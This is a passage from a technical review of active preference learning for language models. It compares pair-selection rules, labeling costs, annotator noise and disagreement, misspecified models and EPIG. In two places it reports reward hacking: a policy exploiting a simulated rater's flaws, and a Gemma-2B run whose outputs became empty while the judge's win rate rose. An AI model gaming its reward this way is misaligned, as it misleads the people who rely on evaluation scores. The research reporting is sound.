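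The paper's most striking figure, a thousandfold saving with a million labels, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted this formula to the win rates of the full method and of offline training:

win rate after n labels = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. If the two win rates are set equal, the saving keeps growing with n whenever the full method has the larger b. For the saving to rise from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million, the full method's b must be about 2.2 times the other method's. Testing the thousandfold saving requires offline training with a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as the study used.

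The formula also assumes that both methods approach a win rate of 100%. In the 2024 experiments, every curve appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the limited capacity of the reward model. If the full method leveled off too, the saving could stop growing long before it reached a thousandfold.

The experiment used a reward model in place of human raters. This simulated rater was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Its answers were drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, so the third premise, that answers follow the response model, was true by construction. The same simulated rater was also used to compute the final win rates, so a policy that learned to exploit the rater's flaws would have scored well.

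### Why large quality gaps can help more than uncertainty

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared nine methods of choosing pairs from a more varied set of responses. Thirty openly available language models each answered about 60,000 prompts. An ensemble of 20 small networks estimated a score and an uncertainty for every response, and each method chose two responses per prompt. A large language model rated responses from 1 to 5.

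The researchers then used each set of labeled pairs to train a language model by DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the average gap between the judge's ratings of the chosen and rejected responses. The last two columns show the improvement over the starting model in the average score on four language model benchmarks and in the score on a reward model benchmark. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

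| Rule | Pair it selects | Rating gap | DPO gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | Any two responses | 1.0 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four random responses and one of the others | 0.9 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst of all 30, after judging them all | 3.3 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | One from a large Qwen model and one from a small one | 1.6 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
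| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain choice probability | 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two likely winners | 0.3 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | A reliable winner and its strongest rival | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | A likely best and a likely worst | 2.8 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap | 2.6 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

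The researchers based the last two rules, which are their own, on the delta learning hypothesis, a 2025 proposal that the difference in quality between two responses matters more for training than how good either one is. DPO makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, so a pair with a clear difference in quality gives the model a clear direction for improvement. The four rules whose pairs had the largest quality gaps also produced the four largest DPO gains.

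The other rules failed for different reasons. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB are designed to find the best response, so they paired two excellent responses of similar quality. InfoMax favored responses from smaller and older models, whose quality was erratic and therefore hard to predict. Its chosen responses had an average rating of only 3.7, compared with 4.5 for random selection, so DPO trained the language model to imitate mediocre answers.

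Let g be the predicted score gap between responses A and B, and let u be their combined uncertainty, scaled by a constant. InfoMax maximizes σ(g + u) − σ(g − u), the width of the plausible range for the choice probability. DeltaUCB maximizes σ(g + u), the top of that range, so it treats uncertainty as a bonus added to the predicted gap. For a pair with g = 0 and u = 2, InfoMax gives 0.76 and DeltaUCB gives 0.88. For a pair with g = 4 and u = 1, InfoMax gives only 0.04, while DeltaUCB gives 0.99.

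Selecting responses by uncertainty alone, as InfoMax does, also had mixed results for reward models. On one collection of prompts, InfoMax scored 0.019 higher than random selection on the reward model benchmark, but Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise. On three other collections, InfoMax did better than random selection on two and worse on one. After DPO, it did worse than random selection on all four.

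DPO training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either of the researchers' own rules produced a better language model than training on 60,000 random pairs. The study did not include a rule that simply picked the largest predicted gap, so this result does not show that the uncertainty estimates were useful. The ensemble took its features from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which had already been trained on a very large set of preference labels. A project without such a model might predict the gaps much less accurately.

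The benefit of selecting pairs also depended on the training method. With SimPO, an alternative to DPO, random pairs gave a gain of 0.166, compared with 0.181 for double reverse Thompson sampling and 0.175 for DeltaUCB. In a separate check, results with SimPO varied by about 0.015 between random seeds, so these differences may be due to chance. Switching from DPO to SimPO while keeping random pairs improved results more than any selection rule did with DPO.

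### A rule that measures something else

The third study tested a rule from *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024). The rule first keeps the prompts for which the policy has the highest entropy, meaning that its possible responses are most varied. From those prompts, it then selects the response pairs with the largest implicit margin, which is the size of the gap between the two responses' scores in the DPO formula.

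Neither step measures model uncertainty about preferences. A request for a poem has high entropy because many poems are possible, even if the model knows what kind of poem people like. A large margin means the model is confident about which response people will choose, so the second step is the opposite of uncertainty sampling. However, *CoAct* (2026), which uses the rule as a baseline, describes the second step as picking the pairs with the lowest certainty. Results for "preference certainty" in different papers may therefore come from opposite rules.

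Muldrew and colleagues chose pairs with large margins to find those on which the model is confidently wrong. DPO weights each update by the probability the model assigned to the person choosing the answer they rejected. If the model assigns A a 95% probability of being chosen, the weight is 0.95 when the person chooses B and 0.05 when the person chooses A.

But the rule cannot identify the wrong predictions in advance. If the 95% predictions are right 95% of the time, their average weight is about 0.10, compared with 0.50 for a tied pair. If they are right half the time, their average weight rises to 0.50, the same as for a tied pair. The weights alone therefore favor large margins only when the model is wrong more often than right. The rule may also help for the same reason as DeltaUCB, by finding pairs that differ clearly.

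The original experiments used two language models with about 800 million parameters, and GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results. Choosing pairs by margin alone raised the win rate by one to six percentage points over random selection in most comparisons. For movie review completions, the win rate was 82% after 256 labels, compared with 76% for random selection, but the lead shrank to two points after 768 labels. For Reddit summaries, the win rate was 60% after 512 labels, compared with 56% for random selection. Choosing prompts by entropy alone made little difference.

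### Testing the rule on newer models

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the two-step rule on four newer language models with up to seven billion parameters. They trained the models by online DPO on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. The judges ranged from a small, weak reward model called DeBERTa to OpenAI's GPT-5, and the same judge usually supplied both the labels and the final win rates. They averaged each result over three random seeds.

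The rule did not consistently improve on random selection. On the harmlessness prompts, its win rate was higher than random selection's in six of 12 combinations of judge and language model and lower in the other six. The table shows the six comparisons with judges from the GPT-5 family on harmlessness and instruction prompts. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the starting model.

| Prompts | Judge | Language model | Random selection | Two-step rule |
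|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 86% | 79% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85% | 66% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 69% | 65% |
| Instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 49% |
| Instructions | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 52% |
| Instructions | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 49% |

Random selection did better in all six comparisons, so the rule seems to have done harm with these judges. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern language model already has most of the knowledge it requires, and that its responses are varied enough for random pairs to work well. That could explain why the rule did not help, but not why it did worse than random selection.

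The two-step rule did appear to prevent some failures. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness prompts with a safety-focused judge called Beaver, random selection lowered its accuracy on standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 15.9. Roughly those figures would result if one run in three lost nearly 30 points and the other two lost nothing. The rule left accuracy almost unchanged. With DeBERTa as the judge, random selection lowered accuracy by an average of 12.4 points and the rule lowered it by 0.4.

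This protection was unreliable. On the instruction prompts, with a Skywork reward model as the judge, Gemma-2B lost more than nine points on average under both methods. With DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points under the two-step rule and gained 1.1 under random selection.

In one of the failures, a Gemma-2B run with the Beaver judge, responses grew steadily shorter until all 16 samples were empty, yet the win rate rose above 70%. Choosing different pairs for such a misleading judge to label does not fix its mistakes.

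### Why the three studies disagree

Oh and colleagues tested entropy and predicted margins, so their results provide little evidence about ensembles that estimate model uncertainty. But this does not explain why InfoMax, which uses such an ensemble, also performed worse than random selection in the ETH Zurich study.

A more likely explanation is that the methods use the compared pairs differently. DPO trains the language model directly on the pair that the person compares, so that pair has to be both informative and a good example to learn from. In the DeepMind method, the label trains a reward model, which can then score other responses. Although the rater compares uncertain pairs, much of the language model's training uses the responses with the highest and lowest scores. Both successful methods therefore train the language model on pairs with large predicted gaps.

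The source of the responses matters too. When 30 models of very different quality write the responses, selecting for uncertainty can favor the erratic ones. Quality varies less when a single policy writes all 16. This may also explain why large gaps helped in the ETH Zurich study, where a strong reward model predicted gaps that really existed, while large implicit margins did not help in another study. The implicit margin comes from the language model's own short DPO training and is zero for every pair before that training begins.

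The studies also use different baselines. The tenfold saving is relative to offline training, while the other two studies compare their rules with random pairs from the same responses. Gleave and Irving also used random selection as the baseline and found no benefit from model uncertainty.

A more recent method, *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), separates the two jobs within DPO. The policy writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each member of an ensemble votes for the best one. When the votes are divided, the annotator compares a pair of responses on which the ensemble's predictions vary widely. For the other prompts, the ensemble labels the pair it is most confident about. The language model trains on both sets of labels, but the ensemble trains only on the annotator's, so that it does not reinforce its own mistakes.

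Divided votes can also mean that several responses are equally good. The method partly guards against this by dropping pairs whose answer noise, averaged over the ensemble members, is above 0.87 bits. This is the entropy of a choice in which one response has a 71% chance of being preferred. A pair passes if half the members give one response a 95% chance of being preferred and the other half give it 5%, because each member predicts little noise.

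Singhal and colleagues report that, on two language models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, their method achieved higher win rates than three other online methods with the same number of annotator labels. The lead was smallest over SEA, a similar method that sends every prompt to the annotator. Part of that lead may come from the extra pairs that the ensemble labels without the annotator. A reward model served as the annotator and also judged these win rates, so the method has not yet been tested with inconsistent human answers.

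### When selection pays for itself

The fifth premise is that the saving in labels exceeds the cost of choosing them. Let c be the price of a label, k the extra cost of selection per label, and s the share of labels that selection saves. If random selection needs N labels, it costs cN, while active selection costs (c + k)(1 − s)N. The two are equal when

s = k / (c + k)

Oh and colleagues found that a cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with the two-step rule and 9 seconds with random selection. Most of the difference comes from generating and scoring responses that nobody will label. In the original experiments on Reddit summaries, Muldrew and colleagues generated pairs of responses for 2,048 prompts and selected 128 pairs to label. To estimate entropy, the two-step version first sampled eight responses to each of 8,192 prompts, or 512 responses per label.

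Suppose the GPU costs $3 an hour and each cycle labels 64 pairs, the size of the training batch. The extra 172 seconds then cost 14 cents per cycle, or 0.2 cents per label.

The same calculation applies to the ETH Zurich study. Generating all the responses took about 600 GPU-hours, and running the selection took 32. Random selection needs only two of the 30 responses to each prompt, or about 40 GPU-hours. Active selection therefore adds 592 GPU-hours, or about 2.9 cents per label at the same price. The table shows how many labels each method would have to save to break even, with human labels at $1.30 and AI labels at half a cent.

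| Method | Extra cost per label | Break-even saving, human labels | Break-even saving, AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step rule | 0.2 cents | 0.2% | 31% |
| ETH Zurich rules | 2.9 cents | 2% | 85% |

Even a twentyfold increase in computing time costs very little compared with human labels. If each cycle of the two-step rule produced only one label instead of 64, the rule would still break even by saving 10% of the labels. The main objection to the rule is therefore that it did not reliably save any labels.

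With AI labels, selecting pairs can take more computation than it saves. In the ETH Zurich study, writing, choosing and judging 10,000 selected pairs would take about 110 GPU-hours, while writing and judging 60,000 random pairs would take about 80. The selected pairs still trained a better language model. If people had supplied the labels at $1.30 each, selection would have cut the labeling bill from $78,000 to $13,000, provided that it reduced the number of human labels needed by the same amount.

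Selection adds the least computation when training already needs the extra responses. The DeepMind method generates 16 responses to each prompt whether it picks the pair at random or by variance, because the policy learns from the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Picking by variance therefore adds only the small ensemble networks.

Paying annotators to wait for the next batch can cost more than the computing. At 56 seconds per judgment, one person takes about an hour to label 64 pairs. If that person then waits three minutes for the next batch, labor costs rise by about 5%, or roughly $4 per batch at $1.30 a label. Annotators can avoid the wait by working on another batch, but its queries will come from a slightly older model.

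Tuning a selection rule can also use up labels. Melikidze and colleagues tried up to 12 combinations of settings for each rule that used the ensemble. This required no new labels, because the AI judge had already rated every response. With human annotators, each combination would need its own labels because it would select different pairs. Twelve trials of 10,000 labels each would require 120,000 labels, twice as many as labeling 60,000 random pairs.

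## When people's answers do not fit the preference model

The third premise is that people's answers follow the response model, such as Bradley-Terry. This held automatically in many of the experiments so far, because a program generated the answers from the same formula that the preference model assumed. Real people hesitate over hard questions, disagree with one another and change their minds. When their answers don't fit the formula, an acquisition rule can be affected more than random selection, because it uses the formula to choose questions as well as to interpret answers.

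### Hard questions

The pairs a model is least certain about are often ones a person finds hard. Keswani and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Boestler and colleagues in which people decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of ten sessions, and six of the pairs came up repeatedly. On some of these six, people departed from their own usual choice 10% to 18% of the time, and they seemed to do so more often on pairs they found difficult.

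Bradley-Terry predicts inconsistent answers on close pairs, so the inconsistency is a problem only when it exceeds what the formula allows. Suppose a person guesses half the time when two options are tied, and never when the score gap is 1 or more. Fisher information is the squared slope of the choice curve divided by p(1 − p). Guessing halves the slope at a tie, so the information from one answer falls from 0.25 to 0.06, while a pair with a gap of 1 still provides 0.20. A slightly easier question is now the best one to ask. If the model leaves out this guessing, query selection will keep favoring ties and overestimate the information from each answer by a factor of four.

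People sometimes answer hard questions by habit rather than at random. A person who cannot decide may always pick the option on the left. If the program always puts the longer summary there, the model will learn a preference for length that the person does not have. If the program randomizes the order instead, the habit only adds random noise to the answers.

There is also a strong argument for asking hard questions. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider an observer who watches an emergency doctor decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The observer wants to know how the doctor weighs treating a patient unnecessarily against missing a heart attack.

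1. Let q be the probability that a patient is having a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient costs c, and failing to treat a sick one costs 1 − c.
2. The expected cost of treating is (1 − q)c, and the expected cost of not treating is q(1 − c).
3. Treating is cheaper when q is greater than c, so the doctor treats every patient whose probability exceeds c.

If every patient has a probability of either 1% or 99%, almost any doctor will make the same decisions, so their decisions show only that c lies somewhere in between. Decisions about patients with probabilities near c are more informative. Laidlaw and Russell prove that ln(2/δ)/(ρε) decisions are enough to estimate c to within ε with probability 1 − δ, where ρ measures how many cases fall close to c. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, ρ is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% probability.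 With a tenth as many cases near c, it takes about 740, and if every case is certain, no number of decisions is enough.

The uncertainty in this result is about facts, such as whether the patient is ill. The doctor applies the same threshold every time, and the observer cannot choose the cases. The theorem therefore supports asking about close calls only if people answer them consistently. Moving a question toward a person's boundary rules out more possible preferences but makes the answer less reliable. The best question for a consistent person is right at the boundary. This is also true under Bradley-Terry noise, although each answer reveals less. If the person guesses on close calls, the best question is farther from the boundary.

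Laidlaw and Russell also consider a doctor who uses only some of the evidence, such as blood pressure and heart rate. An observer who knows which evidence the doctor uses needs about as many decisions as before. If the observer must also infer which evidence the doctor uses, the number of decisions in Laidlaw and Russell's guarantee grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

### Options that are too similar or too different

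Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people also answer unreliably when two options have too little in common to compare. They place each user and each item at a point in a space of features and assume that the user prefers the nearer item. If d_A and d_B are the user's distances from A and B, a standard version of this model is

P(A over B) = σ(k(d_B² − d_A²))

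where k is a constant. Nadagouda and colleagues instead assume that a person misjudges each squared distance by an amount proportional to it:

P(A over B) = σ((d_B² − d_A²) / (τ√(d_A⁴ + d_B⁴)))

The constant τ sets the amount of noise. The table applies both formulas to a reader whose ideal summary has 155 words, with k = 0.02 and τ = 0.5. It shows the chance that the reader chooses the summary closer to the ideal.

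| Lengths compared | Constant noise | Noise that grows with distance |
|---|---|---|
| 145 and 155 words | 88% | 88% |
| 149 and 151 words | 60% | 73% |
| 249 and 251 words | Over 99% | 51% |
| 50 and 250 words | Over 99% | 57% |

The standard formula is clearly wrong about the third pair, since hardly any reader could tell 249 words from 251. The new formula corrects this by treating that choice as nearly a coin toss. But it depends only on the ratio of the two distances, so it predicts a fairly reliable choice between 149 and 151 words, which seems just as unlikely.

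Their selection method, Info-Synth, constructs each pair of options instead of choosing one from a pool. It centers the pair on the current estimate of the user's position, so that both answers are predicted to be equally likely. It then separates the options along the direction in which that position is most uncertain. To set the distance between them, it searches for the value that would make the answer most predictable if the position were known. This keeps the options from being too similar or too different.

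In simulations, Info-Synth estimated users' preferences more accurately than randomly constructed queries did. It also beat an earlier method when answers were noisy, though that method was designed for a different response model. On Reddit summaries, a version that picks from existing pairs predicted one user's choices about as well as a full search by information gain, in much less time. Nadagouda and colleagues justify their formula with examples rather than measurements of how consistently people answer, so it is unclear how different two options must be before answers become unreliable.

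A mistake about the exact shape of the noise may do little harm. Canal, Massimino and colleagues simulated users choosing between foods in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*. The simulated answers had normally distributed noise, but the model assumed logistic noise with a different dependence on the distance between the options. Over 40 queries, two fast approximations to information gain still did better than random selection and two earlier active methods.

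### Annotators who disagree

Suppose half of a project's annotators choose a short summary over a long one 95% of the time, and the other half choose the long one 95% of the time. A reward model with one score per summary receives equal numbers of each answer and predicts 50/50, the same prediction it would make if every annotator were indifferent.

More labels only make the model more confident that the two summaries are tied. If the score gap starts with a variance of 1, the information gain from another answer falls from 0.14 bits to 0.007 after 100 answers, so a rule based on information gain stops selecting the pair. Uncertainty sampling makes the opposite mistake and keeps selecting it. If 60% of the annotators preferred short summaries, the model would predict that people choose the short one 59% of the time, which is not true of any individual annotator.

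A model that distinguishes between raters can fit the same answers better. Suppose the 100 answers come from 20 annotators, who each judged five pairs of short and long summaries. The one-score model gives each answer a probability of one half, so it needs 100 bits to describe the data. A model with two groups needs 1 bit per annotator to state the group and 0.29 bits per answer for the remaining inconsistency, or about 49 bits in all. The data are therefore strong evidence for two groups, even though short and long summaries were chosen equally often overall.

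This works only if each person answers more than once and the project records who gave each answer. If 100 people answer once each, two opposed groups produce the same data as one indifferent group.

Once a model includes the annotators, an acquisition rule can choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. A new annotator's first answer about length provides 0.71 bits about that person's group. Two matching answers identify the group with 99.7% probability, and a third would provide only 0.01 bits, so the next question should go to someone else.

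The choice of annotator also matters, because some are more reliable than others. On a question with a correct answer, an annotator who is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits of information, while one who is right 60% of the time provides 0.03, so the more accurate annotator is worth paying about 18 times as much per answer. RLTHF and AERO, described earlier, involve a simpler choice of this kind, between having a person or a model label a pair.

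The best way to divide labels among people depends on what researchers want to learn. Asking 20 people five times each reveals the two groups, but estimates the size of each only to within about 22 percentage points. Asking 100 people once each narrows that to 11 points, provided the researchers already know that the groups exist and how consistent they are. The people must also be a random sample, which a rule that selects hard-to-predict annotators will not produce. Even perfect estimates would not show which group a shared chatbot should please.

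### Preferences that change

Active preference learning usually assumes that a person's preferences stay the same, that the model can represent them, and that answers contain little noise. Keswani and colleagues doubt that moral preferences meet these conditions. In the kidney study, for example, many people weighed the patients' features differently from one session to the next.

They tested the three assumptions on simulated people, 50 in each condition, who answered up to 50 comparisons. A linear model then predicted 1,000 further choices. They chose the comparisons at random, by information gain, or by a form of uncertainty sampling that picks the pair closest to the model's decision boundary. The table shows how information gain compared with random selection. In the first two rows, the simulated person switched from using every feature to using only the most important one.

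| Departure from the assumptions | Information gain compared with random selection |
|---|---|
| Change after 10 answers, 5 features | Ahead again within about 10 more answers |
| Change after 20 or 30 answers, 10 features | Level or behind for the remaining answers |
| Features missing from the model | Lead shrinks as more are missing |
| Noise added to the score gap | Ahead, even with heavy noise |
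| Weights that vary from one answer to the next | About level at almost every noise level |

Information gain also did no better than random selection, and sometimes did worse, when people whose preferences depended on ten features switched to entirely new weights. Both methods still had outdated answers after a change, but information gain also used them to choose its next questions.

The last two rows differ because of how noise depends on the pair. When noise is added to the score gap, a pair with a larger gap gets a more reliable answer, as in the Bradley-Terry model. When the weights vary instead, doubling the difference between two patients doubles both the gap and the noise, so the answer is no more reliable. In that case, an acquisition rule that favors strongly contrasting pairs gains less from them than its formula predicts.

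### How a wrong model becomes more certain

Statisticians call a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters fits a person. Choosing queries can make the consequences worse, as in the case of the reader who likes summaries of about 150 words.

Suppose the model has a single weight u on length, measured in hundreds of words. In 90% of the candidate pairs, a reader chooses between summaries of 50 and 150 words, and in the other 10%, between summaries of 150 and 450 words. The reader picks the 150-word summary 73% of the time in both cases. The prior for u has mean 0 and variance 1.

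1. No value of u fits all the answers. The choices between 50 and 150 words imply a weight of 1, and the choices between 150 and 450 words imply −0.33.
2. The information from an answer is x²p(1 − p), where x is the difference in length. At the start, this is 0.25 for a choice between 50 and 150 words and 2.25 for a choice between 150 and 450. D-optimal selection therefore asks about 150 and 450 words.
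3. The reader usually picks the shorter summary, so u moves toward −0.33. At that value the two figures are 0.24 and 1.77, so the rule never asks about the more common pairs.
4. The standard deviation of u keeps shrinking, even though the model is wrong.

The table shows the expected results after 100 answers.

| | Weight u and its standard deviation | Picks 150 over 50 words | Picks 150 over 450 words |
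|---|---|---|---|
| The reader | None fits | 73% | 73% |
| Model, random queries | 0.31 ± 0.16 | 58% | 28% |
| Model, chosen queries | −0.33 ± 0.07 | 42% | 73% |

Both models are wrong, but the one trained on random queries identifies the reader's favorite in 90% of the pairs, compared with 10% for the one trained on chosen queries. The worse model also has about half as much uncertainty about its weight, and more answers to the queries it selects would not correct it.

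Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) found the same effect in simulated preference learning in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*. Their simulated people accepted or refused gambles, such as an even chance of winning or losing $10. The model assumed expected utility theory, in which a person weights each outcome's value by its probability. When the simulated people behaved this way, the model learned faster from queries chosen by information gain than from queries chosen at random, and both methods led to nearly the best possible predictions.

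The researchers then simulated people who followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices between gambles better than expected utility theory does. Choosing gambles by information gain now led to consistently worse predictions than choosing them at random, averaged over 1,000 simulations of 100 answers each. The gap was generally larger when expected utility theory fitted the simulated person less well.

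Flexible models such as neural networks can represent far more preferences than a single weight can, so this kind of misfit should be less severe for them. But they can still lack the abilities or information that a question requires.

### Questions a model cannot learn to answer

Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, tested eight active learning methods on answering questions about images, using five models and four datasets. The methods did little or no better than random selection, and sometimes did worse.

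To find out why, the researchers trained a model on a full dataset and tracked the probability it gave to each correct answer. For 25% to 30% of the examples, that probability stayed low throughout training. Many of these questions required the model to read text in an image or use outside knowledge, such as what the symbol on a car's hood means. Others were too vague to have a single answer. Karamcheti and colleagues call such groups collective outliers, because each question looks ordinary by itself but the model can't learn the group as a whole.

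Active learning methods selected these questions early and in large numbers. Uncertainty sampling chose them because the model's predictions remained uncertain. Information gain, estimated with dropout, chose them because the predictions kept varying. The formula for information gain assumes that one of the plausible parameter settings is correct, so it counts this variation as uncertainty that a label could resolve.

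When the researchers removed the half of the pool that was hardest to learn, active learning needed only a third to half as many labels as random selection. Removing the hardest 25% or 10% helped less. This helped diagnose the problem but was not a practical fix, because finding the outliers required labels for the whole pool. On one of the large datasets, training on the whole pool instead of half of it raised accuracy by only two percentage points, so no selection rule could have helped much.

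Chatbot comparisons could contain similar groups. If people prefer the response with correct citations and the reward model cannot check citations, the model may stay uncertain about those pairs however many labels they receive. This can happen even when all the annotators agree, so noisy answers need not be the cause. Karamcheti and colleagues suggest training a classifier to recognize questions that the model cannot learn, which would need examples of such questions.

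### Using labels chosen for another model

People often keep using labels after replacing the model that selected them. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) chose training examples with one model and used them to train another. They tried three types of model on four text classification datasets, including one of movie reviews labeled positive or negative.

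Active learning beat random selection in 60.9% of the reported cases when the same model chose the examples and learned from them, but in only 37.5% when a different model learned from them. In one case, a neural network reached 67.2% accuracy on movie reviews with random examples, 67.0% with examples it had chosen, and 65.1% with examples chosen by a simpler model.

Results were better for finding names of people, places and organizations in text, where examples chosen by either of two models consistently helped the other. But *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) found, on one of the same datasets, that neither BERT nor ELECTRA, two language models of similar size and ability, could replace the other for choosing examples. A more recent measure of uncertainty did not remove the problem on a news classification dataset.

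None of these datasets contained preferences, but reward models have the same weakness. A pair can be informative for one model because it fills a gap in that model's knowledge, and the next model may not have that gap. A developer who expects to replace the model within a year should therefore consider how useful the labels will be later when comparing an acquisition rule with random selection. Randomly selected pairs may teach the current model less, but their selection does not depend on that model's particular gaps.

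### Mixing in random queries

A common precaution is to choose some queries at random. In the example with summary lengths, if half of the 100 queries are random, the weight is still about −0.21, and the model still favors the shorter summary every time. The weight becomes positive only if more than 83% of the queries are random.

Random queries are more useful for detecting the problem. Twenty of them would include about 18 choices between a 50-word summary and a 150-word one. The model trained on chosen queries predicts that the reader will pick the 150-word summary seven or eight times, but the reader would pick it about 13 times. A gap that large would arise less than 1% of the time if the model were right. The developer can then switch to a more flexible model, such as a Gaussian process.

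Keswani and colleagues suggest using a wider range of models from the start, for example by combining linear models and decision trees, though this makes it harder to choose queries efficiently. For preferences that change, they suggest giving older answers less weight. Most such adjustments require some knowledge of why the answers do not fit the model.

### Reweighting the answers

Another remedy is to count each answer in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive weights for a fixed pool in which no item receives a second label. If the pool has N items and the budget is M labels, the m-th label gets the weight

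1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

where q is the probability with which the rule picked that item from those remaining. Random selection makes q equal to 1/(N − m + 1), so every weight is 1. With these weights, the average loss on the labeled items is an unbiased estimate of the average loss over the whole population. This requires every remaining item to have some chance of selection. A rule that always takes the top-scoring item does not meet this condition, but one that occasionally picks at random does.

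Reweighting can greatly reduce precision. Suppose a rule selects 100 queries, and only 10 of them compare a 50-word summary with a 150-word one, although such pairs make up 90% of the pool. Without the correction for a finite pool, each of those 10 answers gets a weight of 9 and each of the others a weight of one ninth. The 10 answers then carry 90% of the total weight, and the estimate is only about as precise as one from 12 random answers. Even a precise estimate would only give the straight line that best fits the whole pool, and that line is still wrong about 450-word summaries.

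Farquhar and colleagues found that reweighting the training examples improved linear regression but not neural networks. An image classifier with about 80,000 parameters did about as well or slightly worse with reweighting. They attribute this to two errors that partly cancel. A flexible network fits its training examples too closely, which makes its training loss too low. Active learning selects unusually hard examples, which makes the loss too high. Reweighting removes only the second error, so it can worsen the network's performance.

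For neural reward models, this suggests reweighting the answers used to measure accuracy but not those used for training. Unweighted accuracy on pairs chosen to be hard would make a reward model look worse than it is.

Sloman and colleagues found another partial remedy, which is to assume that answers are noisier than they are. In a regression test, raising the assumed noise tenfold eliminated the disadvantage of active selection. The improvement was nearly identical when they kept the original queries and changed only the assumed noise, so it came from less confident predictions rather than better queries. However, the model then learns more slowly from every answer, including the reliable ones.

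### Letting people say they cannot decide

Annotators could also have the option to answer "cannot decide." Suppose they use it on 80% of tied pairs and on 10% of pairs where they have a clear preference. If ties and clear preferences are equally likely beforehand, a single "cannot decide" raises the probability of a tie to 89%. With forced choices, similar evidence would require at least two contradictory answers from the same person.

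Letting people answer "cannot decide" removes some of the guessing that makes answers to hard questions misleading. But a tired annotator may choose it to save effort, and each such answer still uses up a query. People may also be undecided without rating both options equally. Someone choosing between two kidney patients may see strong reasons on both sides, or want information that the question leaves out. A model that treats every "cannot decide" as evidence of equal scores would be wrong in both cases.

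The option is less ambiguous when annotators disagree with one another. In the example with two opposed groups, hardly anyone would choose it, because everyone has a clear preference. Many annotators would choose it if they were indifferent. A developer could then tell the two situations apart even if each person answered only once.

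## When the model is unsure about things that do not matter

The fourth premise is that removing the uncertainty improves whatever the learned preferences are used for. This premise can fail even when the model's uncertainty is accurate and people answer exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

Suppose a chatbot has three stored responses to a common question and will serve one of them. Response A scores 5 under every plausible setting of the parameters. B scores 2 and C scores −1 under half the settings, and their scores are swapped under the other half. A person comparing B with C would pick the better one 95% of the time, so the answer provides 0.72 bits of information. Comparing A with B provides only 0.02 bits, because A wins almost every time. Choosing the query with the most information gain therefore means comparing B with C. But the answer is useless for this decision, because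 the chatbot will serve A either way.

The order of B and C would matter if A became unavailable, perhaps because a fact in it went out of date. Without a label, the chatbot would have to guess between them, and its response would have an expected score of 0.5. One label would raise that to about 1.9. The order would also matter if a reward model had to rank every response, or if a policy currently wrote only B and C. The value of the label thus depends on how the model is later used, which the formula for information gain leaves out.

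| Aim | Suitable rules | Compare B with C? |
|---|---|---|
| Learn all the parameters | Information gain, D-optimal selection | Yes |
| Predict the choices that will come up | Expected predictive information gain | Only if their order affects those choices |
| Find the best option | Thompson sampling, expected improvement, maximum regret | No |

### Predicting the choices that will come up

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, measure what an answer would reveal about other answers, not about the parameters. Their rule, expected predictive information gain (EPIG), needs a target distribution, which is the mix of queries on which the model will have to make predictions. If x is a candidate query with answer y, and x* is a target query with answer y*, then

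EPIG(x) = E[H(y*|x*) − H(y*|x*, x, y)]

where the average covers the target queries and the possible answers to x. A program can estimate it in four steps.

1. Draw parameter settings from the posterior and a sample of target queries.
2. For each target query, multiply the probability of y by the probability of y* under each setting, and average over the settings. This gives the probability of each combination of answers.
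3. Compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence between those probabilities and the ones that would hold if the two answers were unrelated.
4. Average the result over the target queries.

Suppose a model does not know whether a reader prefers short or long answers, or whether the reader wants comments in code. The two preferences are unrelated. Half the settings predict a 90% chance that the reader picks the short answer, and half predict 10%. For code, half predict a 95% chance that the reader picks the version with comments, and half predict 5%. The code query has the higher information gain, 0.71 bits against 0.53. But if 10% of the choices the model must predict concern code and the rest concern length, EPIG is 0.05 bits for the code query and 0.29 for the length query. The code query would have the higher EPIG only if code made up more than 37% of those choices.

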